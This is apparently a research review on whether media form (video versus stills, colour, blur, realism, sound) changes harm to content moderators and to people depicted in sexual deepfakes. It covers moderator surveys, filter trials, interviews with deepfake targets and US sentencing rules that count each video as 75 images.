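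People who feel damaged by their job may be more eager to answer a survey about it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying one company and getting answers from 160 of its roughly 200 moderators. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, compared with 35% in the first survey. Self-selection may explain part of the gap, but the second group was also younger, more often male and newer to the job, and may have seen milder material.

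More frequent exposure was again linked to greater distress, but the rise was not steady. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.5 points higher on the 40-point CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often, so weekly or monthly exposure looked hardly worse than rare exposure. Time to recover between distressing files might explain this pattern, but so might other features of jobs that involve daily exposure.

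In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material, but the number of hours did not reliably predict symptoms of PTSD or depression. The researchers note that most moderators had similar hours, probably because employers cap them, so the survey had little chance of detecting an effect.

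These moderators recalled an average of 13 work-related intrusions from the previous two weeks, or about 6.5 a week. That is not much more than the 5.5 that volunteers recorded in the week after one trauma film, but the moderators relied on memory rather than a diary and may have forgotten many. Distress from the worst intrusion predicted the moderators' PTSD symptoms much better than the number of intrusions did.

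Gauthier and colleagues also conducted standard clinical interviews with 19 American moderators and 26 data labellers and technical support workers. Five of the 19 moderators had scored above the PTSD threshold on a questionnaire, but the interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the other workers. The percentage of moderators who score above a questionnaire threshold, such as Spence and colleagues' 53%, therefore does not measure the share with a diagnosis.

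*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest distress scores, from a survey of 134 current and former moderators in Africa. Of these, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. Their average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 in Spence and DeMarco's survey. Moderators exposed more often again had higher distress scores, by 0.9 points for each step on a seven-step frequency scale. The survey recruited partly through moderators' own groups, so the sample may over-represent people with grievances.

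The researchers also interviewed 15 of these moderators, who described many causes of distress besides the content. Some had taken jobs advertised as translation or customer service, and had moved to another country before learning what the work involved. Several said their work permits had expired, which left them afraid of the police and unable to visit home. They also complained of low pay, strict monitoring and counsellors who told managers what moderators had said. Confidentiality agreements made it hard to talk to anyone else. All of these conditions could raise a moderator's distress score, whether the files are photographs or videos.

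### Which features distress workers

Police who investigate child abuse see some of the same material as moderators. Spence and colleagues cite a study in which a quarter of officers who deal with child sexual abuse material scored in the clinical range for depression and anxiety. Spence and colleagues suggest that moderators do worse because they see far more material. Investigators may also see the purpose of their work more easily, since it can lead to an arrest. That would fit the finding that moderators were less distressed when they got feedback on how their work helped users.

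Journalists increasingly have to sort through violent footage filmed by the public. Redmond describes research on photojournalists in which watching one highly graphic video was associated with more distress among those who had experienced more adversity in childhood. If that pattern is general, an employer would need to consider the viewer's history as well as the clip to judge the risk.

People who transcribe recordings often work without pictures, which makes them a useful test of the effect of sound. In one small interview study that Redmond cites, some transcribers reported crying and physical symptoms after traumatic recordings. Researchers in another study suspected that audio with video would be worse than audio alone, but had no data to check. Workers who only listen can therefore be distressed too, though it's unclear how they compare with workers who watch.

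In Abdelkadir and colleagues' interviews, moderators said they wanted software to sort files into categories such as suicide, accidents and sexual content, and to warn them what was in the queue so that they could prepare themselves. A feature that greys out part of an image already existed, but one moderator said it hid violations and made decisions less accurate. Another recalled that the training videos were not violent, so the first real shift was presumably a shock. A video could surprise moderators more than a photograph because a harmless opening can lead to a killing, but the interviews didn't compare the two.

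### Separating form from the rest of the job

The surveys asked about exposure in quite different ways, and none reported separate results for video and photographs.

| Survey | Measure of exposure | Treatment of form |
|---|---|---|
| Holman and colleagues | Hours a day | Five kinds of media added together |
| *Media Exposure to Collective Trauma, Mental Health, and Functioning* | Hours, and how often people saw bloody images | Bloody images treated as one category |
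| *Shared social identity and media transmission of trauma* | Hours a day on five sources | Pictures and videos on social media combined |
| Robert and colleagues | Hours of images, and social media use | Television and internet images combined |
| Redmond | How often people came across coverage | Sound separated from pictures |
| Spence and colleagues | How often moderators saw distressing content | No measure reported |
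| Spence and DeMarco | How often, and what kind of content | Kind of content, such as hate speech, but not form |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Hours a day | Text, photos, audio and video combined |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | How often moderators saw distressing content | Not included in the analysis |

Adding a question about form would help, but the answers would be hard to interpret. If moderators who review videos had more symptoms than those who review photographs, motion and sound might be the cause. But the video team might also see worse content, because the worst killings may reach the platform mainly as videos. An hourly quota of files is also harder to meet with videos, because a moderator can judge many photographs at a glance but may have to watch a clip to the end.

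Abdelkadir and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference in CORE-10 scores between former TikTok and Meta moderators after adjusting for factors such as exposure, drug use and current employment. The adjusted difference was less than a point. Before adjustment, the TikTok moderators, who would have worked mostly on video, averaged 21.1, while the Meta moderators, whose platforms also carry a great deal of text and photographs, averaged 25.9. Comparing only those averages could misleadingly suggest that video is safer.

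Surveys of current staff may also miss the people worst affected because they have left. Among the TikTok moderators, current staff had an average distress score of 17.2, about four points lower than former staff. Unemployment may explain some of this difference, since former moderators who had found other work were less distressed than those who had not. If video drives more people out than photographs do, a survey of the remaining staff could make video look safer than it is.

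A moderation company could run a much better study by randomly assigning moderators to review either videos or photographs for a few weeks, matching the two queues for severity and adjusting the quotas so that neither group had to rush. Moderators could keep the same intrusion diary that laboratory volunteers use, and the company's records would show what each person had viewed, for how long and whether the sound was on.

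## Trials of tools meant to make viewing safer

Some platforms already change the form of what their moderators see. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) recounts that Microsoft released a video tool in January 2019 that could blur footage or turn it black and white, and that Facebook was reported that May to be giving moderators controls to blur images and video or mute the sound. Trials of such tools remove colour, fine detail or photographic realism to test whether viewers are less upset, as they should be if these features add to the harm.

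Trials of these tools are imperfect evidence of which features cause harm. A tool may fail because it removed too little of a harmful feature, or succeed because people like feeling in control.

### Greyscale and blur in real review queues

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) studied Google moderators as they worked through live review queues. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and altered ones for the next two, and filled in the PANAS mood questionnaire at the end of each period. The altered images were in greyscale for 76 moderators and blurred for 37. The first group could restore the colour when they needed it, and the second could clear the blur by hovering the mouse over the image.

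The moderators' positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blur. Neither changed their negative mood. They said greyscale softened the images and blur was frustrating to work with.

Positive mood on the PANAS includes feeling "alert", "attentive" and "determined", so these changes may reflect how the work felt more than how disturbing the images were. Squinting at blurred pictures all day could lower the score even if none of them upset anyone. Everyone saw ordinary images first and altered ones second, so an easier queue in the second fortnight could have had the same effect as a good filter. Only 37 people used the blur, so the trial could have missed a moderate change in negative mood.

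### Blur that viewers can adjust

Das and colleagues thought that moderators might do better if they could control the blur. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to sort images into sexual, graphic and safe. One group saw the images unblurred, and two saw them with a fixed blur, either medium or strong. The other three groups started with a strong blur, which one group could reduce with a slider, another could clear in small patches by clicking, and the third could clear temporarily by hovering. The percentages in the results suggest that each group had between 30 and 38 people.

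Fixed blur lowered the workers' accuracy by about 12 percentage points at the medium level and 27 at the strong level. Workers who could remove the blur were about as accurate as those who never had it.

The slider group reported a more positive mood than the group with unblurred images, but negative mood was similar in every group. The hover group reported less emotional exhaustion than the unblurred group. Participants answered the exhaustion questions by imagining the work as a job, after seeing only nine images, three of them safe. In the hover group, 18% agreed that they would feel emotionally drained, compared with 40% of the unblurred group and 51% of the click group.

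The clicking and hovering versions started with the same strong blur, so the difference between their results probably reflects the annoyance of repeated clicking. People's answers evidently combined their feelings about the pictures and the tool. Das and colleagues point out that knowing they have control can help people, whether or not they use it.

### Random assignment and free choice

Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test of fixed filters. Six of the seven researchers also worked on the bulletproof glass study by McDonough and colleagues, and the two studies used similar simulated moderation tasks. In Study 1, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 images unaltered, in greyscale or blurred. Twenty-four of the images showed disturbing subjects such as dead bodies, torture and self-harm. The researchers had tested the blur beforehand to make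 sure people could still tell what each image showed.

Participants decided whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's, and rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. For the next five minutes, they pressed a key each time they had an intrusion.

Anxiety and negative mood rose by about the same amount in all three groups, and positive mood fell by about the same amount. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The negative mood results were about 20 times as likely if the filters made no difference as if they made one, and the anxiety results were about 25 times as likely. These figures depend on a standard assumption about how large an effect might be, but they are much more informative than simply failing to find a difference.

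The evidence on intrusions is less precise. The blur group had 42% more intrusions than the group who saw ordinary images, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% fewer to 112% more. The greyscale group had 13% more, with an interval from 25% fewer to 69% more. This kind of blur is therefore unlikely to prevent many intrusions in the first few minutes, but greyscale could still prevent up to a quarter of them.

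Real moderators can often choose whether to use a filter, so in Study 2 the researchers let 365 new participants decide. Only 16% chose greyscale and 14% chose blur. Half of those who declined the filters said they wanted to judge the images accurately. Participants who chose a filter and those who didn't again had similar changes in mood and anxiety, and a similar number of intrusions (8.8 with a filter and 9.2 without). Those who chose a filter found their intrusions somewhat more distressing (d = 0.31).

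Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that people who are more easily upset were more likely to ask for a filter, which would explain the extra distress. But the same tendency could hide a benefit, because the filter may have helped sensitive people if they ended up no more anxious than everyone else. Study 1 avoids this problem because it assigned filters at random, and its results make a large hidden benefit unlikely.

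About two-thirds of the people who chose greyscale said it had made the images less impactful, and half of those who chose blur said the same of blur. But the mood, anxiety and intrusion scores showed no evidence of a benefit. A company that judged its tools by asking moderators whether the tools helped could easily get the wrong answer.

### Whether viewers imagine what a filter hides

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because people imagined the details the filters removed. Someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground may picture a corpse, even if the photograph shows a person asleep, and someone who sees a dark puddle in a greyscale image may take it for blood.

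In Study 1, the blur group rated their effort to imagine the hidden details at 3.76 out of 4, and the greyscale group rated their effort to imagine the colours at 2.80. Both groups said what they imagined was fairly clear. The filters didn't make people feel further from the scenes. All three groups scored around 2 out of 5 for feeling as if they were there.

This shows that people tried to fill the gaps, but not that doing so cancelled out a benefit. The two groups answered different questions, and the researchers had no equivalent question for people who saw the ordinary images. In Study 2, they asked everyone how clear the images were in their minds after the task. The average rating was 3.23 out of 4 among people who had seen the unaltered images and 2.84 among those who had used a filter. Filter users apparently didn't mentally restore everything the filters had removed, yet they were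 about as upset as people who had seen the unaltered images.

A simpler explanation is that people react to what they recognise. In Study 1, all three groups correctly flagged more than 13 of the 14 clearest violations on average, so the blur can't have hidden much that mattered. Recognition would also explain why blurring didn't weaken the startle blink in De Cesarei and Codispoti's experiment. A blur strong enough to hide the violence might protect people better, but they would struggle to do the job, as workers with a fixed strong blur did in the trial by Das and colleagues.

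*The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) reports three experiments, each with just over 220 people, which suggest that having to decide what an image shows doesn't add to the harm. In the first, people who judged what the images showed had fewer intrusions than people who judged their composition. The second found no difference. In the third, people who only looked at the images had a larger rise in negative mood than people who judged their content. These results make it less likely that filters are unable to help people whose task is to work out what is in a picture. But someone assessing the composition of a photograph of a corpse still sees the corpse, so the experiments can't show what would happen if people didn't take in the meaning.

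### Imaginary bulletproof glass

Some guides for journalists suggest imagining bulletproof glass between the viewer and the screen. The picture doesn't change, so a trial of this technique tests whether a feeling of distance helps by itself. McDonough and colleagues randomly assigned 100 people to imagine the glass during a simulated moderation task and 102 to do the task without it. The first group described their glass before starting and got three reminders during the task.

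Anxiety rose from about 9 to about 14 out of 24 in both groups, and negative mood also rose about equally. In the five minutes afterwards, the glass group averaged 9.4 intrusions and the other group 9.9.

People who had imagined the glass rated their intrusive memories as less vivid (4.8 against 5.6 out of 7) and less unwanted (5.8 against 6.4). The researchers compared eight characteristics of the memories, but these two differences are large enough to remain statistically significant after correcting for that. Distress was also lower on average, though not reliably. McDonough and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators. That is reasonable given how little the technique did for mood or anxiety, but it may have slightly changed what the memories were like.

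The trial provides little evidence about whether distancing works, because the glass didn't make people feel any further from the images. Most already felt distant from them, perhaps because they were looking at a computer screen. People who felt further away were less anxious and found their intrusions less distressing, but this may be because calm people feel more detached.

Forty people in the glass group said the glass had helped, but their anxiety rose by 6.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the 60 who said it hadn't. As with the filters, people were poor judges of the tool's effect. The researchers think the people who were most upset may have been the most eager to believe the glass worked.

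### Cartoon-style video and pleasant interruptions

Those trials all used still images. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (2024), Lee, Seo and colleagues tested six techniques on video. Forty Mechanical Turk workers used each technique, and another 40 saw unaltered clips. Everyone watched ten 10- to 15-second clips of car crashes and answered three questions about each, such as how many cars were involved. For ethical reasons, the clips showed only collisions between cars, with no visible injuries or blood.

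The workers rated ten negative emotions before and after the task. The table shows how many of these emotions rose significantly and how many of the 30 questions the workers answered correctly on average.

| Technique | Negative emotions that rose | Correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blur | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyscale | 6 | 21.1 |
| Motivational text | 9 | 22.5 |
| Motivational video | 6 | 22.9 |
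| Pleasant clips between the crashes | 1 | 21.1 |
| Cartoon-style conversion | 0 | 13.2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the cartoon style and the pleasant clips reduced negative emotion. Both may well have helped, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. They tested whether each emotion changed within each group, but did not test the groups against each other. With 40 people in a group, a rise can be statistically significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in another, even if the two rises are nearly the same size.

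The cartoon group also got about 40% fewer answers right than the group who saw unaltered clips. Viewers who can't tell how many cars have crashed may be calmer simply because they missed much of the crash. The conversion may also have made the motion jerky, which could have contributed to the effect. Lee and colleagues write that they divided the video into 60 frames and converted each one. If that means 60 frames per clip, the cartoons would have run at only four to six frames a second.

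The result for the pleasant clips doesn't show whether a video's form affects harm, because the crash videos between them were unaltered. The last pleasant clip also came between the final crash and the mood questionnaire, so people may have been reporting how they felt about a baby animal rather than the crashes. McDonough and colleagues cite a trial by Cook and colleagues (2022) in which stress and emotional distress rose among experienced moderators who saw positive images, such as baby animals, during breaks in a simulated task.

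### Photographs turned into drawings

A better filter for testing realism would make a picture look less like a photograph while leaving its content clear. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery Using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of software that comes close to this by redrawing a photograph in another style. The 107 participants, mostly journalists, investigators and others whose work often involves disturbing images, tried five filters: a black-and-white drawing style, a lightly coloured drawing style, a painting style, a blur over the whole image and a blur over only the disturbing part.

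In the first part of the study, participants described one image in each style and rated seven negative emotions from 1 to 5, then rated the originals the same way. The black-and-white drawing lowered the average rating from 2.16 to 1.50, more than half of the largest drop possible on a scale that starts at 1, and 104 of the 107 participants could still say what it showed. The full blur lowered the average from 2.05 to 1.52, but only seven people could tell what was in the picture.

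Each style had a different image in this part, so the scores can't show which style works best. The second part allowed that comparison by using four more images, each in all five styles. On a scale from 1 (not disturbing) to 5 (highly disturbing), the black-and-white drawings averaged 1.98, the coloured drawings 2.44, the paintings 2.69, the fully blurred images 3.00 and the partly blurred images 3.37.

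Oddly, the blurred pictures were more disturbing than drawings that showed the injuries. People may have imagined something worse behind the blur, and one participant complained that some filters "make you imagine whatever you want". But the five versions appeared as a set, so people could see in the drawing what the blur was hiding.

This is the best evidence from any of these trials that photographic realism adds to the immediate impact of a violent image. Nearly everyone could tell what the black-and-white drawings showed, which was not true of the cartoon-style videos. But a drawing removes fine detail as well as realism, and participants could easily guess that the researchers expected it to be less upsetting. Lewitzka and colleagues raise this second objection to a similar study by Besançon and colleagues (2020), in which artistic filters made photographs of surgery less repulsive to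 people who saw both versions. Participants in Study 1 by Lewitzka and colleagues had no unaltered version to compare, which may be why they reported no relief.

Journalists would still need to see the originals. Several participants in Sarridis and colleagues' study suggested using the drawing first, as preparation, or switching to it for repeat viewings. A drawing might also let journalists skip some originals, which would reduce their exposure in a way these ratings don't measure.

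### How much the null results rule out

The trials by Lewitzka and colleagues and by McDonough and colleagues randomly assigned about 100 people to each group. That is usually enough to detect a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations, but not one of 0.2, which is roughly the gap in arousal that Farkas and colleagues found between unpleasant videos and stills. A filter that completely removed an effect of that size could appear not to work in a trial like this.

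Sarridis and colleagues' drawing reduced negative feelings by about 0.7 of the standard deviation between people's scores, and their full blur by about 0.6. If greyscale and light blur worked nearly as well, Lewitzka and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that colour or fine detail causes most of the immediate distress. They are weaker evidence about photographic realism, since a greyscale photograph is still plainly a photograph.

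The images were milder than the worst of what moderators see, and neither team used video. Anxiety still rose by about five points, which was enough to test whether a tool could prevent the increase. The use of car crashes is a bigger problem, because a technique that makes a picture of a dented car less upsetting may do nothing for a video of a murder. It would be rash to rely on cartoon conversion for violent clips without testing it on some.

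The trials also followed people only briefly. Google's moderators used the filters for two weeks but reported only their mood, and the counts of intrusions covered just five minutes. Lee and colleagues followed nine people for three days and contacted them again three weeks later, when none reported significant changes in daily life or emotions. This is unsurprising with so few people and such mild clips. McDonough and colleagues suggest that small benefits might add up for someone who reviews hundreds of images a day. The irritation of working through a blur might add up too.

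The results probably carry over to generated images fairly well, because people could recognise what the light filters left visible whether the image was photographed or generated. Red-teamers differ in that they wrote the request, so they already know roughly what a blurred result contains. This leaves them less to wonder about, but the blur also hides less from them.

### Muting, smaller windows, slower playback and still frames

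None of these trials tested Facebook's mute button, which changes form more directly than greyscale does. They also didn't test a smaller window, slower playback or still frames in place of video. Any estimate of how well these measures would work has to come from the experiments on form itself.

A smaller window would probably make people feel somewhat calmer, as smaller pictures did in De Cesarei and Codispoti's experiment. Muting may help less than people hope when the picture is graphic, since Redmond's participants reacted badly to graphic video even without its sound. It could help more when the worst part of a clip is a scream.

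Slower playback could reduce harm or add to it, because it would give a moderator more warning and more time to look away but would also keep the injury on screen for longer. Still frames would remove both motion and sound, though the comparisons of matched scenes suggest that this would lower arousal only slightly. Stills would also let a moderator skip most of a long clip, but the frame that matters could fall between two of them, and someone would then have to watch the video.

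## Research on people depicted in sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video of a real person, made without their consent. Blurring or muting a video may spare the person reviewing it, but doesn't help the person depicted. Because targets may never watch the deepfake, researchers have interviewed them and asked the public to judge scenarios instead of measuring viewers' reactions.

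Estimates of how many people have been depicted in sexual deepfakes vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. In an older survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the figure was about 14%, but that included threats and any kind of digital alteration. Neither figure separates stills from videos. *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of the research, notes that the terms researchers use also differ in whether they cover images, video or audio.

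### Interviews with targets

The most detailed accounts come from interviews in June 2024 with 25 Australian adults. Fifteen had been targets, and the other ten had made and shared deepfakes of someone else. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covers how and why people made the images, and *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) covers the effects on targets.

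Targets described anxiety, depression, shame and a sense of violation. Stella (all names are pseudonyms) drank heavily afterwards. Kim, who worked with children in a small town, worried about her job and stopped using social media. She also received threats that someone would come to her workplace and kill her mother, so it is hard to say how much of her fear came from the images.

Much of this harm resembles the harm done when someone shares a real intimate picture. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) summarises earlier interviews by McGlynn and colleagues with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse in general. Those interviews also found isolation and a sense of existential threat.

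But the target of a deepfake may also have to prove that it is fake. Stella's ex-partner sent her the pictures, insisted that they showed her, and said nobody else would be able to tell. Someone opened an OnlyFans account in Taylor's name and posted pictures with her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers followed the page and assumed it was her side job. Flynn and colleagues regard this burden of proof as one of the main harms specific to deepfakes.

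Some targets suffered before they knew whether an image existed. Eight of the 15 had faced a threat to create one. A friend told Zara that he could make naked photos of her and send them to other people, and she described severe anxiety about the constant possibility of exposure. An image's form can't explain distress that begins before the image exists. Realism still mattered, because the friend also told her that no one would know the photo was fake, and a threat to draw a cartoon of her would presumably have been less frightening.

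Most of the accounts that Flynn and colleagues quote describe still pictures, although a blackmailer sent one woman both images and videos. None of the people quoted said that motion made the harm worse, but the interviewers don't seem to have compared stills with videos. The 15 participants were people on a recruitment company's list who agreed to talk. Their accounts can show that stills sometimes cause serious harm, but not that stills harm people as often or as badly as videos do.

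People depicted in sexual deepfakes can also face consequences beyond distress. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes Riya, a 23-year-old student whose peers circulated explicit images with her face manipulated. People pressured her to resign from every student organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies. She did not go to the police because she feared publicity and retaliation.

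People have used AI to make new images of known victims of child sexual abuse. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) warns that these images could distort survivors' memories of the abuse, and adds that nobody yet knows whether generated material causes a distinct pattern of trauma. A video might distort memory more than a still image because it shows a whole sequence of events, but this is speculation.

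### Realism, spread and the identity of the maker

Some targets connect their distress with realism. Creatives Unite's *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm* quotes a target named Asato, who told the BBC that the pictures were difficult to look at because they were very realistic. The article compares her reaction to the fear people can feel at the top of a tall building even when they know they are safe. Taylor worried instead that the images could damage her career, especially if people believed them.

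Realism could increase harm both by making an image harder for the target to look at and by making other people more likely to believe it. Whether people recognise the target is a separate matter. If a badly lit collage includes a sharp photograph of a student's face, everyone at her school will know who it is meant to be, even though it may not convince any of them that it is real.

Many targets care how widely the images spread. Breeze Liu, whom Stall quotes in a law article, said that she had to look at the number of views and "how many people have violated you". Others worried more about what they did not know. Kim said, "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." Ashanti pointed out that once a few people have received a picture, nobody can guarantee that it is gone.

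Public surveys on harassment give only limited support to the idea that harm grows with the number of incidents or people involved. In *Online Harassment* (Schoenebeck, Lampe and Triệu, 2023), American internet users judged repeated harassment to be more harmful than a single incident, but harassment by a group no more harmful than harassment by one person. The surveys covered harassment in general rather than deepfakes, and the number of harassers is different from the number of people who see a picture.

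The kind of harm seems to depend on who made the pictures. Stella saw them as part of her ex-partner's attempt to control and humiliate her as she left him. Poppy learned of hers from a stranger's email and felt shocked, exposed and betrayed. Neither reaction is obviously worse. A partner knows who to send the pictures to, while a target who can't identify the maker may suspect everyone.

### How the public judges the harm

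Several experiments have asked people without direct experience to judge sexual deepfakes. None compared a still with a video of the same scene, or a crude fake with a convincing one.

In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a moderately realistic still image. They showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia one full-frontal nude image. Participants knew that the image was AI-generated and showed no real person. They had to imagine that someone had made it from a clothed photo on social media and shared it there.

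In an earlier test, the six pictures had average realism ratings between 2.99 and 3.72 out of 5. Participants in the main experiment rated the harm of creating the image at 4.17 out of 5 for female victims and 4.04 for male victims, and the harm of sharing it slightly higher, at 4.22 and 4.07. So a still doesn't have to look perfectly real for people to expect serious harm. However, the participants were imagining a deepfake of a real person, and may have imagined a more convincing picture than the one they saw.

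The most realistic picture in the earlier test was of a Black woman, yet American participants thought that creating it would harm her less (3.78) than creating the other pictures would harm the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). Realism can't explain this difference, so the victim's identity evidently affected the judgements. Eaton and colleagues attribute the difference to racism combined with sexism.

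Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 American adults to imagine that someone had secretly made a synthetic video of them. The scenarios varied what the video showed, who made it and why. The content greatly affected whether participants found making the video acceptable. In the sexual scenario they objected to least, a partner made the video for sexual pleasure, and 82% still found this unacceptable. When a partner made a video for entertainment that showed them playing a sport, 32% found it unacceptable.

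Respondents were more accepting of a sexual deepfake video of them made by a partner than one made by a stranger, unless the partner meant to harm them. They objected even more to sharing such a video than to creating it, but only about half found it unacceptable to seek one out. Every scenario involved a video, so the results can't show whether respondents would have objected less to a still image. One respondent compared the video to a fantasy that someone writes down or draws, which they couldn't prevent either.

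*Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) tested whether labeling deepfake videos as fictional changes how wrong people judge them to be. In a representative sample of American adults, the label made non-pornographic deepfakes seem much less wrong but made no difference for pornographic ones. In a follow-up, people judged making and sharing deepfake pornography to be as harmful as sharing real intimate images without consent, and slightly more blameworthy.

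Kugler and Pace also found that people saw more harm in a defamatory deepfake than in a defamatory written story. This is the only comparison between forms of media in any of these experiments. It suggests that people think video damages a reputation more than text does, but it provides little evidence of how harmful they would consider a still image.

Two other experiments varied the victim. Fido and colleagues gave 290 people in the United Kingdom one of four scenarios, according to PsyPost's *New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies* (2022). Brigham and colleagues report that these participants expected less harm when the victim was a celebrity, and when the maker kept the image for private use instead of sharing it. In *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ*, 321 people considered the act equally criminal whether the maker had used the victim's face or her body.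 This is a little surprising, because a person is usually much harder to recognise without their face.

Thorn, a child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 84% said deepfake nudes harm the person depicted. Among those who saw no harm, the most common reason, given by 28%, was that the images are "not real", according to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*.

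All these judgements are predictions, mostly by people who have never been targets. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, from the NPCC, which represents British police chiefs, suggests that the public may underestimate the harm, partly because the images don't seem real. Public ratings are therefore weak evidence of how much a target suffers, although they do show what sympathy she can expect.

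### Whether doubt will make these images less harmful

In *Designed to abuse?* (2023), the philosopher Marco Viola and the semiotician Cristina Voto are cautiously optimistic about the effects of deepfakes becoming common. They argue that photographs and videos have a special status for viewers, both as evidence and emotionally. As deepfakes spread, people should come to doubt what they see, and the images should lose that status. Intimate images shared without consent, real or fake, would then lose much of their appeal to perpetrators, who would probably share fewer of them. If the argument is right, a woman whose real photograph leaks might also find it easier to pass it off as a fake.

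There is some evidence that sexual images appeal more to viewers who believe they are real. Marini and colleagues found that people were slightly less aroused by photographs they believed were artificial. Louis, one of the perpetrators in the Australian interviews, described real pictures of women he had slept with as trophies, but when he shared deepfakes, his friends admired his skill.

But Louis still shared the deepfakes. People can take pride in a convincing fake without fooling anyone, and many other motives don't require deception either. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey in which people most often said they made sexual deepfakes to experiment with the technology or show off, and shared them for fun. Of those who shared them, 26% wanted to destroy the target's reputation. Viewers' doubt that a deepfake is real might discourage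 some of this group.

People have also been slow to doubt what they see. Taylor's manager believed the fake account, and viewers in the detection experiments often took generated clips for real even though they knew some were artificial. Neither this nor the growing number of deepfakes refutes Viola and Voto, who were predicting a long-term change. A proper test would track whether people share fewer real intimate images as trust in photographs falls.

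The main objection to sexual deepfakes is that they can humiliate someone without deceiving anyone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that being able to identify intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm. The philosopher Claire Benn argues that a deepfake can be an image "of us", which gives the person depicted grounds to object even though the event never took place.

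The interviews support this objection up to a point. The targets knew the images were fake and felt violated anyway. But many feared that other people would believe the images, and Emilia said no one knew hers was fake. The interviews therefore can't show how much distress would remain if every viewer knew the truth. In Kugler and Pace's study, labels did not make pornographic deepfakes seem less wrong, but people can condemn an act without thinking less of its victim.

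PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports an experiment with over 3,000 American and Dutch adults in which non-sexual deepfakes lowered politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. If the same applies to sexual images, viewers' doubts about whether an image is real would protect targets less than Viola and Voto hope. Such doubts would probably still help someone like Taylor, whose manager might have asked her about the account before assuming it was hers, but they would do much less for someone whose ex-partner is using the pictures to frighten her.

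### Crude stills and convincing videos

A convincing still image can probably harm its target as much as a video can. Riya's peers needed only images to drive her out of student life, and a blackmailer can threaten someone with a single picture.

There is much less evidence on crude stills. Idris, another of the perpetrators, thought deepfakes were harmful when someone maliciously made them look real, and harmless when they were clearly a joke. He had made sexual images of a male friend to tease him, so he had an obvious interest in thinking this. Luca printed fake sexual pictures of his friends on T-shirts and found it funny. Neither man's friends took part in the study, so it doesn't show whether they agreed.

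A crude picture that spreads through a target's whole school could hurt her more than a polished video that only strangers see. If the audience is the same, a convincing fake is likely to hurt her more than a crude one, because she also has to persuade people that it is fake. A video could do more harm than a still if it is more believable or shows more sexual acts. Motion itself may add little harm, but no study of targets has tested that.

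The research gap is even larger for sound, because none of these studies examined a cloned voice in sexual material. A familiar voice could identify someone whose face isn't visible, or convince a relative who would have doubted the picture alone.

In an experiment, researchers could describe the same sexual act, maker and audience to every participant and vary only whether the deepfake is a crude still, a convincing still, a silent video or a video with a cloned voice. They could also survey targets about which form they faced and who believed it. Eaton and colleagues could start with their existing data, because their participants rated both how realistic the picture looked and how much harm it would do.

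## How laws, age ratings and severity frameworks treat form

Legislators, judges and film classifiers have had to decide how much form matters without such experiments. Some of their rules assign a number to the difference between a video and a photograph. These rules show what institutions considered fair or workable, and most have little to do with how viewers react.

### The American rule that a video equals 75 images

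US federal sentencing for child sexual abuse material gives the most explicit weight to form. Judges work out an offence level, from 1 to 43, by adding levels for aggravating features. That level and the defendant's criminal record determine a recommended range of months in prison. In 2003 Congress added a table for the number of images. It adds two levels for 10 to 149 images, three for 150 to 299, four for 300 to 599, and five for 600 or more.

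Under the official commentary in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines manual (2025), each video counts as 75 images for the table. A computer-generated picture counts as one image, the same as a photograph.

In the appeals court opinion *United States of America v. Robert Haggerty*, Smith (2024) recounts where the number came from. When the Commission asked for comments on how to count videos, federal public defenders wanted each one to count as a single item, like a photograph. The Department of Justice replied that a video with even one second of sexually explicit conduct was more serious than a still. It calculated that counting every frame would make a minute of video at 24 frames a second equal to 1,440 stills, but thought this would be inappropriate. Instead it proposed adding two or three levels whenever an offence involved video, because of "the increased harm caused by moving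 videos".

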